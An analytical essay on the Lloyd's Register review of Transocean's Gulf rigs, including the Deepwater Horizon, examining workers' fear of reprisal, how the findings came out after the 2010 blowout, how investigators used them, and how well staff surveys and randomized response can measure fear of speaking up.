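Most of the workers who feared reprisal must also have trusted the rig's managers with a safety concern. Suppose the "almost everyone" who trusted the managers was 90 percent of the crew. If 54 percent feared reprisal, the two groups add up to 144 percent, so at least 44 percent of the crew belonged to both. That is about four out of five of the workers who feared reprisal, so the two answers must refer to different things.

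One difference is in what the worker reports. The reviewers suggested that a significant part of the fear concerned dropped objects and near misses. One worker wrote that he was "petrified of dropping anything from heights". He was afraid of losing his job, not of hurting someone, since a barrier kept people out of the area below. A worker like him could readily tell his supervisor about a corroded ladder but hide that he had dropped a wrench.

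The reviewers were too generous in thinking that this explanation reconciled the result with their favourable view of the rig. They called it only "likely", so they had apparently not asked the fearful workers which reports they had in mind. A dropped object that misses everyone was also Newman's own example of the incidents that led him to order the review. If the crew was most afraid to report such incidents, the company was missing the warnings it most wanted. A worker who expects to lose his job over a dropped wrench also has little reason to expect leniency if he admits that he noticed a kick late.

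The other difference is who receives the report. Workers felt they could influence only the problems that the rig could solve itself. The August article quoted the reviewers on "a significant level of mistrust between the rigs and the beach", meaning the managers on shore. One worker wrote that "the company is always using fear tactics" and that "all these games" tire your mind. A third of the Deepwater Horizon's workers thought that Transocean's 2007 merger with its rival GlobalSantaFe had made safety worse. Workers on the four rigs widely resented what the reviewers saw as a stifling bureaucracy imposed by managers on shore.

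Most of the complaints concern things that only people on shore could change. The rig's managers could not rewrite the manual, abolish the daily card, send the rig to a shipyard, undo a merger or change how the company promoted people. They could get a spill cleaned up or stop a badly planned lift, and the crew trusted them to do so. Many of the conditions for a major accident are also controlled from Houston. For example, the rig's crew could not have recertified the blowout preventer, however well they got on with their supervisors.

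A concern could still reach the shore and get a response. Tyrone Benton, who operated underwater robots on the Deepwater Horizon, told the BBC that a robot's camera had spotted a leak on one of the blowout preventer's control pods some weeks before the explosion. A control pod receives the rig's commands and operates the preventer, and the rig had at least two. By Benton's account, his supervisors told BP and Transocean, whose managers decided to shut down the leaking pod and rely on the other one. CBS News, which relayed his account, also quoted a University of Texas drilling expert who called the decision to keep the preventer operating "unacceptable". Benton spoke to the BBC after the disaster, not to Lloyd's Register. If his account is right, nobody punished him and his supervisors passed on what he had seen, as the crew said supervisors did. In that case, fear of reporting did not affect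 the outcome, because people he could not influence made the decision.

The crew's support from their own managers was also conditional. Supervisors backed "legitimate" concerns, and workers expected full backing if a concern was justified, but a worker often can't know in advance whether it is. An odd gauge reading may mean a serious problem or a faulty gauge, and the worker has to speak up before anyone can tell which. The most useful reports about rare accidents are often this uncertain, and most such reports turn out to be false alarms. The published findings do not show how managers treated workers whose concerns turned out to be wrong.

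Two findings suggest that Houston was not the only source of the fear. The crew complained of unsafe behaviour on the rig itself, which their own supervisors could have stopped. Rates of fear also seem to have differed widely among the four rigs, although all belonged to the same division. If workers had feared only the head office, the rates should have been closer together. A rig's older troubles, its dealings with managers on shore, or the people in charge offshore must have made some difference. The question about reprisals, at least as the newspapers and the Commission reported it, did not ask workers whom they feared.

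## April to September 2010: who had the findings, and how they became public

Lloyd's Register's two reviewers left the Deepwater Horizon on 16 March 2010 with the crew's answers, and the well blew out 35 days later. It is not known whether anyone at Transocean heard about the fear of reprisal in those five weeks. The division summary is dated 2 July, 73 days after the blowout, and the public first learned of the review on 21 July.

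| Date in 2010 | Days from the blowout | Event | Who had the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 35 before | Interviews on the rig end | The reviewers |
| 20 April | 0 | Blowout | The reviewers; Transocean uncertain |
| 2 July | 73 after | Date on the division summary | Lloyd's Register, and Transocean then or soon after |
| 21 July | 92 after | First New York Times article, on the rig report | The newspaper and its readers |
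| 4 August | 106 after | New York Times article on the division summary | The same, now for all four rigs |

### Who could have read the review before the blowout

Reuters, The Bulletin and Parker Waichman all described the rig report without giving its date or naming the people who received it. Lloyd's Register probably finished it before 2 July, because the division summary of that date draws on the work from all four rigs. If so, the report was finished within 108 days of the interviews. The blowout came about a third of the way through that period.

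Auditors often meet briefly with a site's managers before leaving. If the reviewers did so on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig's managers could have heard about the fear of reprisal five weeks before the blowout. None of the three outlets mentions such a meeting or a briefing for Houston. Lloyd's Register visited all four rigs that month, so it could reasonably have compared them before reporting anything to its client.

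The dates also affect how much weight to give the favourable verdict. Lloyd's Register issued the division summary, which described the rig as "relatively strong", after the rig had sunk and eleven men had died. Hindsight could have made the reviewers harsher, or concern for a client facing lawsuits could have made them milder. They may also have settled their ratings in March and left them unchanged, which would be the most reassuring explanation.

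The press accounts do not list BP among the review's readers, or the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling. In 2009 the agency had given Transocean one of its top safety prizes, citing "outstanding drilling operations" and a "perfect performance period". Newman (2010), in *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Strategy and Implications*, quoted this praise to Congress five weeks after the blowout.

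Transocean's board knew about the accidents that had led to the review. Newman told Congress that he had found the 2009 accident record unacceptable and had advised the directors to withhold all executive bonuses for the year, which they did. The directors probably also knew that a review was under way, because the company's letter to shareholders mentioned one. But there is no evidence of whether or when they saw what the crews had said.

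Managers in Houston were probably the first to read the review, which was awkward because it reflected badly on their office. According to Parker Waichman, the reviewers wrote that the fear of reprisal was "seen to be driven by decisions made in Houston". They also found that many workers had entered fake data in the START system, which distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. Managers who wanted to know the truth would have found the review valuable, but others could have ignored it without anyone outside the company noticing.

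### What Congress asked for

On 30 April, ten days after the blowout, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2010) asked for any documents relating to the causes or potential causes of the accident, to be delivered by 7 May. A company could decide that a survey of the crew's attitudes was unrelated to those causes and leave it out without refusing the request.

On 11 May Rahall (2010), who chaired the House Committee on Natural Resources, asked Transocean for full, unredacted copies of documents going back to January 2000. Newman testified before the same committee on 27 May. He told its members that Transocean had never compromised on safety and never would, and cited the best-ever injury rate, the government's prize and the withheld bonuses. He did not mention the review in his written testimony, although he had ordered it because of the same accidents for which the executives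 had lost their bonuses.

The omission is odd, because an outside review ordered months before the disaster would have supported Newman's claim that the company was "not complacent about safety". His advisers may have feared that the committee would ask to see it, or nobody may have thought to mention it, since the testimony is short and mostly about the well. If Lloyd's Register had already briefed Houston, Newman was praising the company's safety to Congress while his staff knew that only about half the crew had said they could report mistakes safely. If it hadn't, he may not have known about the findings.

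The findings mattered while the well was still leaking. In the same testimony, Newman told the committee that the Development Driller II was moving into position to drill a second relief well or help in other ways. Its crew had answered the reviewers' questions two months earlier. BP and the government agencies directing the response had an interest in knowing whether those workers would report a problem. Fear was probably less common on that rig than on the Deepwater Horizon, so the findings might have reassured them.

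The first specific request for the survey came after the New York Times had described it. On 23 July the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010), the parent of the subcommittee that had written in April, wrote to Newman, citing the newspaper's story of the previous day. It asked for all documents about safety on the rig since January 2005, "including any surveys of rig workers' attitudes", by 30 July, and for a briefing by 4 August. The committee's reliance on a newspaper suggests that Transocean had not yet handed over the rig report.

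Snow reported in *House panel asks Transocean for data on rig before blowout* that the committee had a second reason for writing. Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, had testified that day before the federal board of investigation that the crew had set the general alarm to "inhibited" mode. He said supervisors had told him they didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean replied by email that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. Williams had raised the matter on the rig, and it became public through his sworn testimony after the disaster, by which time he was also suing the company.

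### The newspaper articles and Transocean's reply

The New York Times published its first article, *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010), online on 21 July and in print the next day. Urbina wrote that the newspaper had obtained two Transocean reports, the survey and the equipment assessment. He did not identify the source, who could have been someone at Transocean or Lloyd's Register, or one of the lawyers and officials who were by then collecting documents.

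Transocean responded by giving reporters a summary of the review, in which Lloyd's Register called the rig's overall safety management "relatively strong". Transocean's spokesman, Lou Colasuonno, said the newspaper had taken criticisms out of context. He told Reuters that presenting the survey only in a negative light "directly contradicts the inspectors' clearly stated findings".

He had a point about some of the coverage. Kane (2010) wrote in *Workers on 'doomed' BP rig feared reprisal for reporting safety issues* that many workers feared reprisals if managers learned of their concerns. That was broader than what the crew had said, because almost all of them felt able to take a concern to the managers on the rig. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the crew was afraid to speak to anybody.

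But the summary also included the poor result on reprisals and the reviewers' admission that this seemed at odds with their own view of the rig. In the remarks that Reuters quoted, Colasuonno objected to the emphasis but did not dispute either point. Publishing the whole 33-page rig report would have let readers judge the context for themselves, but Reuters mentions only the summary.

The second disclosure came on 4 August, when The New York Times reported on the review of the Houston office and the other three rigs, using what it again called confidential internal reports. It noted that Transocean had 14 rigs working in the Gulf and 139 worldwide. The review had found similar complaints elsewhere in the division, which made it harder to read the July story as a description of one unlucky rig.

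Two days later Newman spoke to investors. His prepared remarks, in Transocean's *Q2 FY2010 Earnings Call Transcript* (2010), covered the families of the dead, the effort to plug the well, the search for the cause and the market for rigs. He did not mention the review, although Transocean had told shareholders in its letter for 2009 that it was under way. He said the company was answering requests for information from Congress, the administration and BP. BP may therefore have received the review that summer, but Newman did not list what Transocean had sent.

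By contrast, Transocean voluntarily published its drilling contract with BP alongside its quarterly accounts, so that investors could see the clause under which, in its view, BP had to pay for the pollution. The contract helped Transocean's case, but the review could hurt it, so the company had little reason to publish the review unless required to.

### Lloyd's Register and the Senate

Lloyd's Register said much less than Transocean. After the August article, it told Energy Voice that its own staff and ModuSpec had produced the reports quoted in the press, which it called confidential. It said it was cooperating fully with a Senate subcommittee under Senator Frank Lautenberg and with other official inquiries. It promised to explain "the content and the context" of the reports in due course, and said that further comment could prejudice the investigations.

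This was normal for a firm whose client owned the work, but it meant that the people best able to explain how the rating fitted with the fear of reporting were not doing so in public. Meanwhile, readers heard the reviewers' favourable verdict from Transocean, which had paid for the review. Energy Voice does not report the outcome of Lautenberg's inquiry, and Lloyd's Register gave no date for its promised explanation.

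### The British report reaches a trade union

Outsiders did not learn about the British regulator's report on the North Sea rigs until September, seven months after Transocean received it. The report leaked to the RMT, a union that represents offshore workers, and *US rig owner Transocean accused of compromising safety in North Sea* (Macalister, 2010) broke the story in The Guardian on 5 September.

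TIME (2010), which saw the report's six-page summary the next day, reported that the inspectors had interviewed about 150 workers and managers on four rigs. That is about 37 a rig, close to the 40 or so interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon, so the British complaints came from a similar number of interviews per rig, although the published extracts give no percentages. Workers who were bullied felt unable to report it for fear that managers would blame them. According to the report, senior officials came offshore on "VIP trips with superficial tours of the rig". The rigs had few safety representatives, and they seldom met.

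Jake Molloy, a regional organizer for the union, told TIME that three Transocean workers in the North Sea had recently settled wrongful dismissal claims out of court, on secret terms. He thought the dismissals did the most harm to the remaining workers, by making them less willing to report accidents or stop a job. Molloy was arguing his members' case and gave no figures. His claim is also hard to test because the settlements are secret, so outsiders can't find out what the three men had done.

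Members of Parliament questioned Paul King, Transocean's managing director in Britain, on 7 September, the first day of their inquiry into offshore safety and two days after The Guardian's story. King accepted that the report contained "positives and negatives" but said the company had found no "widespread" evidence to support the accusations (Mason, 2010, *Transocean denies staff bullied over safety fears in North Sea*).

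In the British case, unlike the American one, the regulator had written the report itself, so it knew about the fear and the unreported events in its own area months before anyone else outside the company. It issued no enforcement notices and took no other visible action in those seven months. After the leak, its spokesperson told SHP Online that it did not want to comment in detail because the report was not public.

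### The trial

The trial over responsibility for the blowout made more of Transocean's papers public in 2013. Associated Press reported Newman's testimony about the review but did not mention the review among the exhibits, so its account leaves unclear how much of the text came out in court. By then, investigators had published extracts from the review in their own reports.

Ambrose, Transocean's lead investigator, told the court that his team had not considered the company's earlier safety problems. The Maritime Executive's *Transocean Witness Says 2010 Gulf Rig Was Well-Maintained* (2013) quotes him as calling them "a different set of issues". This implies that a review Transocean had ordered because of those problems played little or no part in its account of the disaster, even though the company already had it.

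### No duty to show it to anyone

None of the letters, statements or press reports refers to a rule that required Transocean to give the review to its shareholders, BP or the Minerals Management Service. The congressional requests came after the accident and did not amount to a standing duty to report.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined one possible source of such a duty, the rules on what companies must tell investors, and called American financial regulation "absent" on health, safety and environmental reporting. Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, did call for disclosure of key performance indicators, including non-financial ones, but only those that managers used to run the business and that would matter to investors. Transocean's injury rate easily fitted that description because it affected bonuses, but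 a one-off survey of four rigs probably did not.

Britain had gone somewhat further by addressing directors. Guidance from 1999 included questions for them on whether their company continually identified and assessed its significant risks, including those to health and safety. The 2013 edition of a later guide recommended that each director look at audit results at least once a year and make sure the information reached investors. American regulators had still not issued comparable guidance on major offshore accidents when the Board published its report in 2016. Even the British approach relies on companies to report bad news about themselves, and its guides are mostly advice.

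Norway's offshore regulator found that many companies that later had major accidents had seen clear and repeated signs that their safety barriers were deteriorating, but had not recognized them as alarming or had handled them badly. A rule requiring companies to send surveys to directors or inspectors would therefore have given someone else the chance to notice such signs, without guaranteeing that they would.

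The leak gave many people that chance at once, and the House committee acted on it within two days. Investigators would probably have found the review anyway, since they went through the company's files, but they did so because eleven people had died. If the cement had held, Transocean would have received the same findings about the same four rigs and could have kept them to itself.

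## 2011 to 2016: what investigators made of the review

Newspapers had published only extracts from the review, but official investigators could read the documents. The U.S. Coast Guard and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cite copies with page numbers beginning "TRN-HCEC". These letters fit the names of Transocean and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which asked for the papers in July 2010, so the company probably did hand them over. The National Commission, the Coast Guard and the Chemical Safety Board all drew on the review but came to different conclusions, partly because they quoted different parts of it.

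### The National Commission

The National Commission discussed the review in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the chapter on the industry's safety culture in its final report. It wrote that the survey "hints at the organizational roots of the problem", meaning the mistakes of Transocean's crew. These included monitoring the well inadequately and not diverting the mud and gas away from the rig in the first minutes of the blowout.

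The Commission did not say which of the survey's findings led to which mistake. Fear of reprisal doesn't explain either mistake well, because a crew that doesn't notice gas entering the well has nothing to report. The reviewers' remark that the crews "don't always know what they don't know" fits better. It also agrees with the Commission's explanation that people on the rig often made critical decisions without understanding how much depended on those decisions.

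The Commission put overall responsibility on BP, which as operator was in the best position to promote a culture of safety on the rig. The review could not support that conclusion, because the reviewers on the rig had interviewed only Transocean's staff.

### The Coast Guard

The U.S. Coast Guard went further and concluded, partly from the review, that Transocean's failure to instill a culture of safety had contributed to the disaster. Transocean's policy required every employee to stop a job to prevent an incident, and the rig had a long list of known faults. Yet according to the Coast Guard, no crew member called a time-out for safety before 20 April, and nobody reported unsafe conditions to a government agency. The Coast Guard's explanation was that Transocean had not given the rig's managers any tool for assessing the combined risk of the faults, and that its workers were afraid. Since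 an unplanned stop was also expensive, the crew was unlikely to report even the risks it had recognized.

To support the claim about fear, the Coast Guard quoted the reviewers' finding that 43.6 percent of participants worked with "a fear of reprisal if an incident or near hit occurred". This is narrower than the fear of "reporting problems" that newspapers described, because it concerns what happens to a worker after something has gone wrong. The reviewers linked this fear to the way the company investigated incidents.

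The Coast Guard could have made a better case from the same review. About half the workers had said that some of their colleagues were uncomfortable calling a time-out, and nobody called one. The Coast Guard also left out the finding that almost everyone felt able to take a concern to the rig's managers, who would have had to back any worker who stopped a job.

The Coast Guard suggested another reason for the silence. It compared the rig to Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988, and to the "normalization of deviance" there, in which people get used to departures from the rules until they no longer see them as dangerous. The Deepwater Horizon crew routinely bypassed a system that cut the electrical power to keep gas away from sparks, because restarting it was a nuisance. A worker who does this regularly may not be afraid to report it but may not realize there is anything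 to report, and asking him about reprisals won't reveal that.

Other evidence the Coast Guard collected supports the crews' complaint about investigations. In August 2008 the rig lost all electrical power, which it needed to hold its position over a well, for two minutes. Transocean blamed a failed governor, a device that regulates an engine's speed, which was more than 15,000 hours past its recommended maintenance. But a senior surveyor at the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected the rig, testified that one failed governor should not black out a rig of that class. In the Coast Guard's view, Transocean never found the precise cause. A year later, BP's inspectors noted that 26 of 28 people lacked training in Kelvin TOP-SET, a method for investigating incidents.

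The international safety code for ships also gave crews a way to pass on bad news, though they seem not to have had it in mind. The code requires a company to name a person ashore who monitors safety on each vessel and has direct access to the company's highest management. At the hearings, the manager who held this role for Transocean's North America Division showed very little knowledge of the code and could not explain how the company complied with it. This route therefore probably gave the crews little influence in Houston, as they may have thought.

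The Coast Guard's appendix summarizing audits and surveys of the rig does not include the review. It covers only BP's inspection of September 2009 and the equipment assessment of April 2010. It lists each fault, from damaged glass in a lifeboat to corroded pipes that should have stopped operations, with the regulation it broke and the penalty that would have followed. Fear of a supervisor doesn't break such a regulation, so the review would have been hard to include.

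The Coast Guard also warned about classification societies, which inspect ships for the owners who pay them and do only the work those owners request. Lloyd's Register is one, and Transocean had hired it. (The Coast Guard dated the hiring to March 2010, the same mistake the newspapers made.) The reviewers had some reason to please Transocean but none to invent bad news about it, so their finding on fear deserves more trust than their favourable verdict on the rig.

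### The Marshall Islands, Transocean and the court

The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator published its findings in August 2011. In its executive summary, it blamed the blowout on departures from well control standards and government-approved plans, and on a failure to react to several signs that the well was flowing. None of these causes involves the workers' willingness to speak up. The Administrator dealt mainly with the rig as a vessel, which was its responsibility as the flag state.

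The Marshall Islands also had its own record to defend. The Coast Guard thought it had "effectively abdicated its vessel inspection responsibilities" by leaving them to private firms. Its Administrator credited the escape of 115 people partly to "the robustness of the underlying regulatory system". The two authorities thus disagreed about whether the safety system around the rig had worked. Transocean had paid Lloyd's Register to answer a similar question about the company.

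The leader of Transocean's own investigation testified in 2013 that his team had set aside the company's earlier safety problems. But the review did reach the litigation in New Orleans. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites the division summary as an exhibit among the papers of a witness, Stephen Bertone. By 2015 the Board could download the summary from a public website of trial documents, so anyone could have checked the newspapers' version against the original.

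### The Chemical Safety Board's critique

The Board was the last to discuss the review, in April 2016, and examined it most closely. It had concluded that neither BP's culture nor Transocean's promoted process safety, and it wanted to know why a professional assessment had been so favourable.

The Board began its argument by quoting at length the verdict that the rig was "relatively strong", then noted the workers' view that their influence ended at the rig. It took this as a sign of how much depends on a company's most senior leaders, because a rig's managers can't create trust in head office by themselves.

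The Board then compared two of the crew's opinions with the evidence from the well. The crew had called the THINK process sound and said it contributed to safe working. But the Board wrote that Transocean's planning and risk management at Macondo "lacked implementation", and several THINK plans were vague about the well's hazards. The crew had also felt good about safety on the rig, but judged it by lost-time incidents, which are a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. The workers may have been sincere in both cases, but their answers would still have misled anyone who wanted to know how well the rig was protected from a major accident.

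The Board concluded that a survey of perceptions isn't enough. An assessor should also find out why people hold their views and what assumptions lie behind them, then compare all of this with what they do. Suppose a driller had told a reviewer in March 2010 that the THINK process worked. The reviewer could then have asked to see the plan for the next pressure test and asked the driller which reading would count as a failure. If the plan didn't specify one and the driller didn't know, the reviewer would have found a gap in the preparation that the driller's first answer hadn't revealed.

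This is good advice, but the THINK example proves less than the Board suggests. A worker can believe that a process is well designed and also know that his crew applies it badly, so the crew's answer and the Board's evidence may both be right. The Board also described the review's findings as "positive", and its chapter on culture does not mention the fear of reprisal, the belief that investigators looked for someone to blame, or the fake data on the START cards. These were perceptions too, and they pointed to real trouble. The fault therefore lies more in how the reviewers summed up the answers than in the workers' ability to judge their own company.

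The Board still wanted more surveys. After the disaster, the federal offshore regulator had published a policy statement listing nine marks of a strong safety culture, including a workplace where people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The Board called this a commendable first step and recommended compulsory regular assessments of willingness to report, the effectiveness of workforce participation, drift away from safety policies, and managers' commitment to process safety. It also suggested developing industry-wide methods. Such methods would have helped in 2010, when Transocean had only four rigs to compare and could not tell whether a crew in which half the workers feared reprisal was unusual for the Gulf.

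The Board doubted that a company could improve its culture just by declaring better values. It cited the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins's example of seat belt laws, which drivers at first resented and many obeyed only to avoid a fine. Over time, wearing a seat belt became a habit, and now people think it sensible. On a rig, the equivalent would be for managers to keep checking whether crews follow the plan for a pressure test.

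### Kathleen Sutcliffe's assessment of BP

The Board found the same weakness in an assessment of BP. BP had commissioned Kathleen Sutcliffe to write an expert report on its safety culture for the federal court in New Orleans, which she completed in October 2011. She described a strong safety culture as one that leaders enable by emphasizing safety, staff enact by putting safety policies into practice, and the organization elaborates by rigorously examining its performance and improving its policies as a result. She concluded that "BP succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing the company's regular efforts to learn from incidents.

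The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that Sutcliffe had not assessed whether anyone followed BP's policies at Macondo. This is a serious gap by her own standard, since the second of her three elements is about putting policies into practice. While Transocean's reviewers had relied too much on what workers said, the Board thought she gave too much weight to policies and programmes.

She also argued that a strong safety culture cannot prevent every accident and that individuals sometimes act against their organization's commitment to safety. The Board agreed with the first point and opened its chapter with it. It rejected the second as an explanation of Macondo, because many decisions at both companies had led to the blowout. Sutcliffe was right that one blowout does not prove a company's culture is weak, since even a careful company can be unlucky. But the case for BP then has to rest on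 how its staff worked, and she had not examined that at Macondo.

BP's own investigation is evidence against her conclusion, because an organization that examines itself rigorously would have started with the management and organizational factors behind the blowout, and BP did not analyze them. The National Commission reported that Najmedin Meshkati, a University of Southern California professor who sat on the National Academy of Engineering's committee, criticized BP for this. The Board asked what it conveyed about the company's values if even a disaster of this size did not make it look for systemic causes.

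A harsher assessment had not protected BP either. In 2007, James Baker's panel told BP that it emphasized personal safety and did not do enough for process safety. An independent expert then reported every year on BP's response, and for 2009 he still found that much work remained. The panel had examined BP's refineries in the United States, and the expert's reports covered those refineries and the managers above them, but nobody was doing the same for BP's wells in the Gulf.

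### The kick of 8 March

The reviewers arrived on the rig four days after a kick in the well that the crew had taken about half an hour to notice. It was the closest precedent for the blowout, on the same rig and in the same well. The passages from the review that the National Commission, the Coast Guard and the Chemical Safety Board quote when discussing the rig's culture do not mention the kick, so it is unclear from them whether any worker brought it up or whether the reviewers knew of it.

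There are innocent reasons why the kick might not have come up. Kicks are a familiar part of drilling and nobody was hurt, so the crew may not have thought of this one as an incident. But a driller who thought investigations were about blame also had a good reason not to mention it to two strangers.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board faulted the investigation of the kick for concentrating on technical matters and ignoring human and organizational factors. Two people whose job was to ask about such factors were on board the week after the kick, talking to the crew. Their visit was a missed opportunity to ask why it took so long to notice the flow and what happened afterwards to the men on duty. Transocean would have learned more about its process safety from the answers than from any percentage in the survey.

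The kick may also have raised the share of workers who said they were afraid, because it happened only days before the reviewers asked the crew about reprisals after an incident. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an even larger share was afraid on the Marianas, which was no longer at Macondo.

### Was the review a warning of this accident?

Three of the reviewers' findings could count as warnings: inexperience, deferred maintenance and fear. Inexperience comes closest to what went wrong on 20 April, and others had noticed it too. In January 2007 auditors warned Transocean of a possible knowledge gap between senior staff near retirement and newcomers. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, BP's inspectors wrote in September 2009 that the rig's personnel had changed "at all levels and all disciplines" within eighteen months, and that losing more experienced people could harm its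 performance.

Still, the Chemical Safety Board saw evidence of confirmation bias in how the crew read the pressure test. Even experienced people have this tendency to interpret new information as support for what they already believe. The reviewers' remark gave Transocean reason to think that its crews might misjudge a hazard, but no way to know which one or when.

The maintenance finding helps explain how bad the accident was more than why the well flowed. BP's inspectors had also advised Transocean to overhaul some original parts of the blowout preventer by the end of 2009, and the Coast Guard found no evidence that it had done so. The inspectors had tested three of the four pumps that remove water from the hull, and all three failed. Transocean already knew of these problems from the inspections, so the review added only the crew's opinion of the reason for them.

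Fear could have caused the blowout only if someone noticed a danger and kept quiet, and witness accounts of that day suggest otherwise. During the executives' tour that afternoon, one man stayed behind on the drill floor because the crew was having a "little trouble" with a seal. At about 9:30 p.m., some twenty minutes before the first explosion, the chief mate heard the driller and his supervisor discussing a difference in pressure. They had noticed something odd but did not understand it in time.

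The clearest case of a reprimand came after the explosion, when, according to the chief engineer, the captain screamed at an officer for pressing the distress button. Fear of the captain did not stop the subsea supervisor from trying to disconnect the rig from the well, even though the captain had told him not to.

The evidence is incomplete because the people who knew most about the drill floor died. All eleven victims were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the area where the rig stored its mud, and nobody can ask them whether they had doubts they did not voice. Fear could also have caused harm earlier, if workers hid small mistakes that would have shown managers how slowly the crew was noticing kicks. That is plausible, but the investigators did not show that it happened.

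Fear was also common on rigs that did not blow out. The Marianas had the highest share of fearful workers and had drilled the first part of the Macondo well without a disaster. Fear alone is not enough to cause a blowout, but it could still raise the risk. Even a much more dangerous rig will usually go years without a blowout, so we would expect the Marianas to have a safe record whether or not fear raises the risk.

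The fact that the blowout happened on one of the more fearful rigs is weak evidence that fear matters. Suppose the yearly chance of a blowout is 1 in 100 on a fearful rig and 1 in 1,000 on a calm one. With two rigs of each kind, the chance that a single blowout happens on a fearful one is about:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91$$

If fear made no difference, the chance would be 0.5. Someone who thought both theories equally likely before the accident should afterwards consider the first about 65 percent likely. Even this small change depends on the Deepwater Horizon having been one of the two more fearful rigs, which is probable but not certain with so few answers.

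The review therefore gave managers who read it in the spring of 2010 good reason to deal with the fear, but not to expect a blowout that April. Transocean did have more specific warnings. On 5 April it sent its crews or managers an advisory about monitoring the barriers in a well. On 14 April, six days before the blowout, it issued another about the same hazard that the Deepwater Horizon would face. Gas had entered the riser of a different Transocean rig, and the company had lost 11.1 days of work and about £5.2 million. The Coast Guard listed both advisories in its timeline but did not record whether anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had read them.

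## How well staff surveys detect fear of speaking up

Fear of speaking up is harder to measure than most opinions because it affects who fills in a survey and what they write. A worker who dislikes the food on a rig has no reason to hide it, but one who expects to lose his job over a complaint may think an honest answer is just as risky. When a survey finds almost no fear, workers may be relaxed or may be too frightened to report it.

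### How fear distorts the result

Frightened employees can skip the survey, give safe answers, or leave the company before it takes place. In his 1965 article *Randomized Response*, Warner distinguished people who refuse to take part from people who answer falsely. He doubted that reassurance would help much with some questions, because people are reluctant to confide in a stranger or to have a secret recorded on a form with their name on it. Warner was thinking mainly of embarrassment. Fear of sanctions can also deter truthful answers, as Höglinger and Jann point out in *More is not always better* about questions on shoplifting and tax evasion.

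A short formula combines the first two effects:

$$\text{share who report fear} = \frac{F a c}{F a + (1-F)\,b}$$

*F* is the share of staff who are afraid, *a* is their response rate, *b* is everyone else's, and *c* is the share of frightened respondents who admit their fear. The numerator counts the frightened people who respond and admit their fear, and the denominator counts everyone who responds. The formula assumes that nobody falsely claims to be afraid.

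Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are afraid to speak up. Half of them fill in the survey, compared with 80 percent of the others, and 60 percent of the frightened respondents admit their fear. The company receives 680 forms, a 68 percent response rate that many managers would be pleased with. Because 120 of the 680 respondents admit fear, the company concludes that 18 percent of its staff are afraid, when the true share is 40 percent.

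Both effects matter in this example. The result would have been 29 percent if every frightened respondent had been candid, and 24 percent if frightened employees had responded as often as the others but been no more candid. Whenever *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the result is *F* times *c*. A survey can therefore understate the fear even if every employee returns a form.

On the Deepwater Horizon, the reviewers came to the workers, so giving a safe answer was probably easier than avoiding the reviewers. Of the workers who took part, 54 percent reported fear of reprisal. If frightened workers took part as readily as the rest, and 80 percent of the frightened workers answered candidly, then about two-thirds of the crew were afraid.

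Surveys can also overstate fear. Angry employees may see a survey as their one chance to complain, while contented ones may not bother with it. If 80 percent of the frightened staff in the example had responded candidly and only half of the others had responded, the measured share of frightened staff would have been 52 percent, which is too high.

The formula covers only current employees. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees are afraid, 100 of them resign during the year, and the company replaces them with 100 newcomers who have no reason yet to be afraid. The true share of frightened employees falls from 30 to 20 percent, although managers treat bad news the same way as before. A company that repeats its survey every year could mistake this for progress. Interviews with former employees would help, at least if someone other than the company conducts them.

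A company knows only how many people responded and how many of them reported fear, which isn't enough to work out four unknowns. If it assumes that the answers were honest, it can calculate limits on the share of staff who are afraid. In the example, 120 people reported fear and 320 did not respond, so the share is between 12 and 44 percent, depending on how many of the non-respondents are afraid. That range is wide even though 68 percent of staff responded, and the true share could be above 44 percent if some respondents hid their fear.

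### Randomized response

Warner proposed a way to ask sensitive questions so that no single answer reveals the respondent's position. To apply it to fear of reporting, each employee privately spins a pointer that lands on "I am afraid to report safety problems" 75 percent of the time and on "I am not afraid to report safety problems" 25 percent of the time. The employee then answers only "yes" or "no", according to whether that statement is true of them. Since nobody else sees where the pointer lands, a "yes" may come from a frightened employee who got the first statement or from an unafraid one who got the second.

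The company can still work out the total. If 30 percent of the staff are afraid, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 40 percent. To work backwards from 40 percent, it subtracts the 25 percent that would have said "yes" if nobody were afraid and divides the result by 0.5. In general, if *p* is the chance that the pointer lands on the sensitive statement and λ is the share of "yes" answers, the estimate is:

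$$\hat{F} = \frac{\lambda - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

The cost is precision. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives the variance of the estimate, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$SE = \frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}}$$

The number of respondents is *n*. The table shows the formula's results for a true rate of 30 percent if everyone tells the truth.

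| Way of asking | Standard error, 1,000 people | Standard error, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Randomized, sensitive statement 75% of the time | 3.1 points | 15.5 points |
| Randomized, sensitive statement 60% of the time | 7.9 points | 39.4 points |

The 75 percent version has roughly twice the standard error of a direct question, so it needs about four times as many people for the same precision. In Warner's example, where the true rate is 50 percent, a standard error of 5 points takes about 100 people with a direct question and 400 with the pointer.

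Better protection makes the estimate less precise. In the 75 percent version, someone who says "yes" has a 56 percent chance of being afraid, and someone who says "no" has a 13 percent chance. A manager who got hold of the answers could not be sure who was afraid, but he would know whom to suspect. In the 60 percent version, someone who says "yes" has only a 39 percent chance of being afraid, but even a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of almost 8 points.

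The method is nearly useless for a rig. In a survey of 40 people with a true rate of 30 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 60 percent, and about 2 percent of such surveys would give an estimate below zero.

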